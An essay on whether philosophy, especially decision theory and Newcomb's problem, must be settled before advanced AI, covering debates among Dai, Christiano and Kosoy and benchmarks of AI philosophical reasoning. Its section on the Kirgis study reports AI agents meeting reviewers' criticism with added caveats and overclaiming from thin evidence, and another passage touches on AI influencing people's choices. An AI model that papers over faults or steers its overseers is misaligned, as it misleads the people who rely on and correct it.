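Academic philosophers had been working on Newcomb's problem for about fifty years when the PhilPapers survey asked them about it in 2020. Of the 1,071 who answered, 31.19% accepted or leaned towards taking one box and 39.03% towards taking both, according to PhilPeople's *Survey Results*. The survey recorded other answers from 30.81%. Another 714 people skipped the question or said they didn't know enough about it.

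Specialists were less divided. *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, a LessWrong post, reports that 73% of the 48 decision theorists favoured two boxes and 21% favoured one. The post, which calls the decision theorists "astonishingly wrong", also compares the results with a similar survey from 2009, limiting the comparison to similar departments, and finds that two-boxing had become more popular among their decision theorists. But there were only 31 of these specialists in 2009 and 22 in 2020, so the change could easily be due to chance.

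Specialists may know the arguments best and have mostly reached the right answer, or people who already find causal reasoning attractive may be more likely to become decision theorists. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations, so it is weak evidence about how many boxes to take.

It is better evidence about people. If there is a right answer, either most academic specialists are wrong after decades of work, or Yudkowsky and his colleagues are wrong about one of the central cases for their theories. Either way, a group of intelligent people has thought hard about the question and is confident of a wrong answer, which is what Dai feared in 2013. Most philosophers in the same survey thought their subject had made progress, with 41.69% saying a lot and 46.59% a little, while 3.83% said none.

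### Dai's later criticism and Kosoy's answer

In 2025 Dai argued that AI safety researchers had inherited too much of Yudkowsky's confidence. He said they treated decision theory as the most important open philosophical problem, thought academic philosophers were bad at their jobs, and assumed they could solve any philosophical problems they needed to while building a safe AI. Dai agreed that academic philosophy has serious faults but thought the problems were also hard. He argued that if the world has few competent philosophers, it isn't ready for advanced AI, and that such a shortage doesn't give anyone "a license to wing it". He admitted that he had benefited from the attention to decision theory.

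Dai compared AI companies to a firm trying to build a fusion reactor with engineers but no physicists. The only professional philosopher he knew of at such a company was Amanda Askell of Anthropic. Carlsmith now works there too, but a second philosopher would not change his argument much.

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, strongly disagreed. In her view, academic philosophers historically lacked the right tools, and theoretical computer science, especially the theory of AI, now makes their problems tractable. She also rejected the division between ethics and decision theory, because she thought it made little sense to discuss an agent's values without asking how they function in its mind. She wanted a single theory of agents that covers values, decisions, beliefs and learning.

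Kosoy expects such a theory to be simple where the question is simple. "What does it mean to have preferences?" may have a short answer, while "What do humans prefer?" does not, just as the laws that form continents are simpler than the shape of Africa. She agreed that researchers can be careless about real puzzles, but thought they can also be so sceptical that they discard every useful idea before it is developed.

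Another commenter replied that Kosoy's tools would remove whatever made people care about the questions, because adopting a formalism redefines the problem so that the formalism's answer becomes the right one. The programs that cooperate by proof support both views. With computer science, a vague question about trust between strangers became a theorem, but a causal theorist can accept the theorem and still say that cooperating in a single prisoner's dilemma is irrational. Kosoy's method may therefore solve the technical parts of decision theory sooner than it settles the old dispute.

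### A limited AI for one task

By 2018 Yudkowsky no longer advised starting with an AI that needs most of these answers. He told Cohen that the first general AI should do one bounded task that would keep the "unaligned AGI built 3 months later" from destroying the world. He said this first AI could plausibly use CDT if it thought only about things near it in space, time and probability, was not superintelligent in every field, and could not freely modify itself.

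These limits would keep the AI away from the cases where CDT does badly. An AI that never thinks about distant superintelligences can't respond to their threats, and one that ignores wildly improbable scenarios won't base its plans on them. The ban on self-modification would stop the AI from removing the other limits.

The builders still make philosophical commitments. They have to decide which thoughts are dangerous, which is why Yudkowsky wanted them to understand LDT even if they used CDT. They also have to decide what counts as finishing the task and which side effects are acceptable. These commitments depend a lot on the task. One commenter on Dai's criticism suggested an AI that enforces a ban on other AIs, or one that only uploads people. Enforcing a ban requires a view about when it is right to use force. To upload people, the builders need to know whether a person survives the process.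 In the 2020 survey, 54.23% of philosophers thought that replacing a brain with a digital copy means death, and 27.46% thought it means survival.

### Staying out of the dispute

A more modest plan is to have an AI avoid any act that relies on a decision theory people might not endorse on reflection. It could check what CDT, EDT and LDT each recommend, act freely when they agree, and otherwise ask its overseers. The person who raised this idea in the discussion of Tyre's question had no opinion on whether it was more promising for decision theories or for values.

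Having the AI consult several decision theories should work well for ordinary tasks, on which the theories nearly always agree. But in Newcomb's problem the AI has to take one box or both, and if nobody is available to ask, it needs a default. An AI that receives a threat must likewise either pay or refuse, and if its default is to pay, it invites threats. The builders must therefore choose a policy for disputed cases, and that choice is a small piece of decision theory. They also have to choose which theories the AI consults, and they can't include one that nobody has thought of yet.

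### How much has to come first?

Christiano thought people could postpone much more than this. In his 2013 exchange with Dai, he asked for one hard philosophical problem that people must solve before human-level AI arrives, and an argument for why. He wanted AIs to pursue what people would pursue after thinking longer, and to leave their owners in control meanwhile. He argued that there are usually many ways to build something, so it would be surprising if every way required solving the same philosophical problem.

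Dai replied that each design has its own hard problems, so one example would not be enough. One problem in Christiano's design is what it means for people to "remain in control" when an AI inevitably influences their options and choices. Christiano answered that people don't need a formal definition of something to achieve it. That seems right for ordinary kinds of control, such as being able to switch a machine off, but it is less convincing when an AI can predict which of two wordings will get people to agree.

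Dai worried more about competition. Careful owners would have to make each new kind of AI safe before using it, while others would start at once because they cared only about the near future or had simple goals that were easy to put into a machine. Since AIs are easy to copy, the careful owners could lose most of the world's new wealth to the others after even a short delay. Dai thought only a singleton, a single authority able to control the use of AI worldwide, could prevent this. Christiano agreed that a singleton would help with this, as with any dangerous technology, but saw no reason to think it was the only thing that could. In a later exchange about AIs that act only as their overseers would approve, he thought oversight might add less than 1% to their running costs.

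They also disagreed about when philosophical mistakes start to do serious harm. Christiano's best guess was that people could do many centuries' worth of thinking before they needed to answer these questions. He very tentatively guessed that all the issues he could think of might together make a 5% difference over the next few hundred years of such thinking. Dai suggested that philosophical mistakes may already have done great harm, for example if people built large nuclear arsenals because they cared too little about distant strangers and future people. Christiano thought that better philosophy would have reduced the nuclear danger only slightly, and that peace and stability mattered far more.

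Christiano was counting thinking time, not calendar time. If AIs think 100 times as fast as people, 200 years of thinking takes two years, and the AIs do most of it. People would then still rely on AIs for much of the philosophy, but later and under supervision. The researcher who doubted that MIRI's work would apply to early AIs proposed something similar. He or she suggested building systems not much more powerful than people and using them to solve the foundational problems before building anything stronger. Both plans assume that people can recognise good philosophical help, and that they will stop and use it before competition pushes them to build more powerful systems.

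### A long pause

The alternative is to stop building more powerful AI until people have done the philosophy. Dai told Christiano that if nobody were trying to build general AI, people would have much more time for these problems and a much better chance of getting them right. Christiano thought that giving up the technology or seriously slowing it didn't look attractive or feasible. Kosoy supports restrictions on superintelligence, but says that even close to the best case they only provide more time, and the final solution has to come from technical research.

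A pause commits people to fewer philosophical answers than any AI design does, because it fixes nothing permanently. But some people who might have lived longer with an advanced AI's help would die during the pause. Anyone who supports a century-long pause must therefore think that a better chance for future generations outweighs those deaths, and philosophers disagree about how to make that comparison.

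More time helps only if people use it to get closer to the truth, and fifty years of work on Newcomb's problem has produced better arguments but no agreement. A longer pause could involve many more researchers, better tools and perhaps more intelligent people, but they would still have to decide when their philosophy was good enough to end the pause. If they waited for agreement, they might wait forever, and they don't yet have any other test of philosophical success.

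## What present AI systems show

Even without such a test, researchers can give today's language models philosophical tasks and have experts judge the results. A model that did philosophy reliably well would be the kind of program Yudkowsky thought improbable in 2012, because its builders would have got right answers without knowing why. To assess Dai's worry about a lag, researchers would need to compare the models' progress in philosophy with their progress in skills like coding and mathematics, which developers can score automatically.

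### Newcomb's problem as an exam

In 2024 the decision theorist Caspar Oesterheld and several colleagues published a set of questions that separates understanding the rival decision theories from choosing between them. Its capability questions have answers that supporters of every theory accept, while its attitude questions are about issues that decision theorists disagree on, such as how many boxes to take in Newcomb's problem.

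The current version, DTBench, has 407 capability questions and 130 attitude questions, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. A second expert independently checked the answers. Random guessing would get 40% of the capability questions right. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 gets 98% right, or all but about eight, as Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues report in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (2026). The best models therefore rarely go wrong about what each decision theory implies, even in cases involving copies and predictors, though philosophers have never disagreed much about that.

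The 2024 study also found that models which did better on the capability questions tended to lean towards EDT on the attitude questions. This would be stronger evidence for EDT if human experts agreed, but most of the specialists in the 2020 survey favoured taking both boxes, which EDT advises against. At least one of these groups therefore tends towards the wrong answer despite understanding the subject well.

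A model can also come to favour a theory for reasons unrelated to the theory's merits. After the Kimi experimenters trained the model in prisoner's dilemmas against copies of itself, 24 of its answers to the attitude questions changed from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and two changed the other way, though nobody had shown it a new argument. The experimenters also asked Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 100 times each which theory they preferred, and both chose functional decision theory every time. Those 200 answers are far from independent, because they came from only two models, which had presumably learned from much the same writing.

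In tests like this, a model that favours functional decision theory, or another member of the LDT family, will also often look like a supporter of EDT unless the questions include cases like King Solomon's. A model may act differently from how it answers in an exam, as Carlsmith's distinction between capability and disposition implies.

### Judging arguments instead of conclusions

In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) tried to test models on questions with no accepted method for settling them. They had experts rate arguments, because people who disagree about a moral theory can often agree that a particular objection to it is weak.

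One item in the dataset is an argument that supposedly derives a moral conclusion from purely factual premises. The premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true. The conclusion is that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline. One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". This is a mistake, because the premise is only about what Aunt Dahlia believes, and she could believe it even if she were wrong. Three experts gave this critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05 out of 1, but Claude Opus 4, a leading model in 2025, gave it 0.9 and called it "devastating". A better critique is that the "ought" is in the second premise, since to say that all her beliefs are true is partly to say that people ought to do whatever she thinks they ought to do. The experts gave that one 0.95, 1 and 1.

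The first version of the dataset had 951 critiques, and Emery Cooper, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, rated nearly all of them. She and her colleagues measured disagreement between two raters as a weighted average of the differences between their scores, with 0 meaning identical ratings. Oesterheld's ratings of 209 critiques differed from Cooper's first ratings by 0.139. The ratings from GPT-5, the best model they tested, differed from hers by 0.208.

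Six experts also rated all or part of a random set of 52 critiques, then discussed their ratings for seven or eight hours. They were told not to change a rating merely because others disagreed. Only three large disagreements remained afterward. The raters could agree on an objection's strength while disagreeing about whether its conclusion was true.

This is good evidence that people can judge philosophical arguments more consistently than philosophical conclusions. But the raters were a small group of collaborators, and a different group might have agreed on different scores. One of the three remaining disagreements was about how compelling an intuition was, and disagreements of that sort have kept the dispute over Newcomb's problem going.

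The models gained little from thinking for longer. With extended reasoning, Claude Opus 4.1 ranked critiques slightly more accurately and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly less. Cooper and colleagues guess that companies train this kind of reasoning mainly on mathematics and code, where answers are easy to check, and that the training doesn't carry over to philosophy. That would support Dai, although the models date from 2025 and later ones do better.

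### How fast the scores are rising

By August 2026 the dataset had grown to 1,461 arguments, and the researchers had made it the largest part of a Conceptual Reasoning Index.

| Part of the index | What the model does | Weight | Estimated highest possible score |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMCA | Rates arguments, as the experts did | 60% | 85 |
| ACCoRD | States probabilities and preferences, which should be consistent | 20% | 100 |
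| DTBench | Answers the capability questions on decision theory | 20% | About 100 |

According to Epoch AI, the score for rating arguments is the correlation between the model's overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100. Because the experts' ratings are noisy, an ideal judge would score about 85. The highest possible score on the whole index is therefore about 0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91. The best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6.

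A model fails a consistency test if, for example, it assigns a higher probability to "insects are conscious and deserve moral concern" than to "insects are conscious". Failing many such tests is a good reason to distrust a model's reasoning, but passing them is a weaker reason to trust it, because a model could be consistent and still wrong about nearly everything.

Scores on the Conceptual Reasoning Index have risen in a roughly straight line since late 2024, and so has the best score on Epoch AI's index of general capabilities, which has gained 14 points a year. The two indexes use different scales, so their slopes can't show which kind of skill is growing faster. Comparing the parts of the Conceptual Reasoning Index is more informative. Models are near the ceiling on questions with definite answers but still well below it on rating arguments. This fits Dai's fear of a lag, though the decision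 theory questions may simply be easier. The lag may not last long on this test, since Cooper and colleagues loosely expect models to start reaching the ceiling for rating arguments in about a year.

A model at that ceiling would agree with these experts about as well as they agree with one another, and the test could not measure any further improvement. A model that correctly rejected a popular argument for a reason none of the raters could follow would lose marks. The test also covers only the evaluation of arguments, which is one of the three activities into which Dai divided philosophical reasoning. Cooper and her colleagues hope to add a measure of how well models produce arguments.

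Scale Labs used a larger group of experts for its test of moral reasoning, in which a model either advises someone facing an everyday dilemma or makes a high-stakes decision itself. The model has to explain its reasoning, and 53 experts in moral philosophy helped write a separate marking scheme for each case. Using more experts makes the standard depend less on one group's tastes, but a marking scheme probably can't give much credit for a consideration its writers never thought of.

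### Mathematics, where a computer can check the answer

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, produced largely by a model it had not released. They form 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation with roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Most results took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. About 42% of the main results came with a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

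OpenAI warned that some of the other results might contain errors. A day later it withdrew three manuscripts because of a wrong sign, as Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reported, and revised fourteen more. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he also expects some errors, possibly serious ones. He is mainly concerned about the proofs that have no Lean version.

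When a computer can check a proof, it matters little that nobody knows how the model found it. Such checking also makes the model useful even if it fails often, because the failures waste only computing time. By OpenAI's account, the model failed on thousands of problems.

Even in mathematics, a computer can't check everything about a proof. In September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion, along with a proof in Lean. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge then showed that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the written paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen believes that the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but people have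 to confirm that the statement says what they meant, which is often most of the work in philosophy.

People also have to decide which results matter. Of thirty manuscripts in his field that Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at, only seven seemed relevant to him, Infobae reported. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read a paper on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have put it "straight into the bin". An unreadable proof can still be checked if it has a Lean version, but readers are the only check on a philosophical argument, so an unreadable one is worth very little.

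### Research that no program can mark

Machine learning research is easier to check than philosophy but harder to check than mathematics. Experiments give feedback, but no program can reliably determine whether a question was worth asking or whether the results answer it.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to a leading conference but were not yet public. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect that new data differ from the data a model was built for. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use, and separate funds for experiments. The two papers' authors then reviewed what the agents wrote.

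The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. People had to fix only one technical fault for them, which was in the software that ran the agents. Nine of the eleven collaborators whom Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve.

The authors nevertheless rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. Each agent had started with reasonable ideas, tested them on too little data, and given up its most ambitious aim within ten hours. One tried a few signals from inside a model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal would, which its reviewer called "a huge leap". AI reviewers had pointed out many of the same faults during the work, but the agents responded by adding caveats. They left more than half of their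 budget for using the model unspent.

The case for delegation depends on the AI noticing when a way of thinking is not working and finding a better one. Roughly as Dai would predict, these agents dropped promising ideas too early and kept weak ones too long, but were very good at steps where the computer immediately showed them whether they had succeeded.

The agents' own reviewing tool never accepted a draft, which agrees with the human verdicts. This is weak evidence that the tool can judge papers, because both papers were bad and a tool that rejected everything would have done just as well. The study is also small, and its human reviewers had already answered the same questions in their own way and knew that an AI had written the papers. Another run on one of the questions, using GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in similar ways, so the problem probably isn't limited to one model. Kirgis and colleagues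 plan to repeat the experiment with stronger models.

### What philosophers say about using AI

Philosophers have also described using AI in their own work, though nobody has compared their results with what they would have achieved unaided. In February 2026 the philosopher Will MacAskill told the podcast host Rob Wiblin about a theory he was developing in population ethics, which compares the value of different possible populations. His theory holds that variety is valuable in itself, so each further copy of the same kind of life adds less value than the last. According to the show's summary, MacAskill credits ChatGPT Pro with "enormous uplift" in formal analytic philosophy, because it let him formalise parts of the theory that were beyond his mathematical training.

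If he is right about the benefit, it came in the part of his work that is most like mathematics. Other people can check the formal results, but they can't check in the same way whether variety is valuable in itself.

The philosopher Daniel Kaufman, in *Some skepticism about AI enthusiasm among philosophers*, objects to using AI to do philosophy at all. His post appeared on the widely read philosophy blog Leiter Reports in August 2026. Kaufman denies that the point of philosophy is to accumulate truths, since the same theories keep returning after philosophers have supposedly refuted them. He thinks philosophy is more like literature, so it matters who expresses an idea, and that philosophers need to work things out with one another. He also doubts that software can help anyone understand beauty or obligation if it can't feel or care about anything.

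One reader, A.B. Jimenez-Cordero, replied that philosophy can produce results without establishing settled truths. Philosophers learn which objections each theory faces and which versions of it survive them, largely by testing theories against objections and then revising the theories. Jimenez-Cordero expects AI to excel at this because the main difficulty is the number of combinations. Ten theories and twenty objections make 200 pairs to examine. Another reader thought philosophers might still gain something from working through a problem themselves, even if an AI could do it faster.

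None of these opinions about what philosophy is for rests on a measurement. A complete map of the objections would be useful, but anyone who had it would still have to choose a theory. A different difficulty for Kaufman's view is that an AI facing the two boxes in Newcomb's problem has to act, even though philosophers can leave the problem open for another fifty years.

### Beyond the reach of human judges

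Yudkowsky's argument looks weaker than it did in 2012 when applied to philosophy that experts can grade. Nobody gave Claude Opus 5 a theory of what makes an argument good, yet it does fairly well on an index that mostly measures how closely a model's ratings of arguments match those of experts. He could reply that people know it does well only because they had the experts' ratings for comparison. Builders now have the start of a track record, but it covers only arguments that people can already judge.

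None of this reveals much about a superintelligence. The agents in the Kirgis study may have failed at tasks that the next few models will do easily, so their failures don't show that a far more capable AI would fail. Present models don't install their successors' decision theories, so their answers about Newcomb's problem don't show what they would do if they could.

The successes are no easier to extend, because the experts have never had to judge arguments selected by a superhuman search. Cooper and her colleagues deliberately included some bad arguments that had fooled their best AI judges. Collecting arguments that fool the experts would be much harder, because someone would first have to notice that the experts had been fooled.
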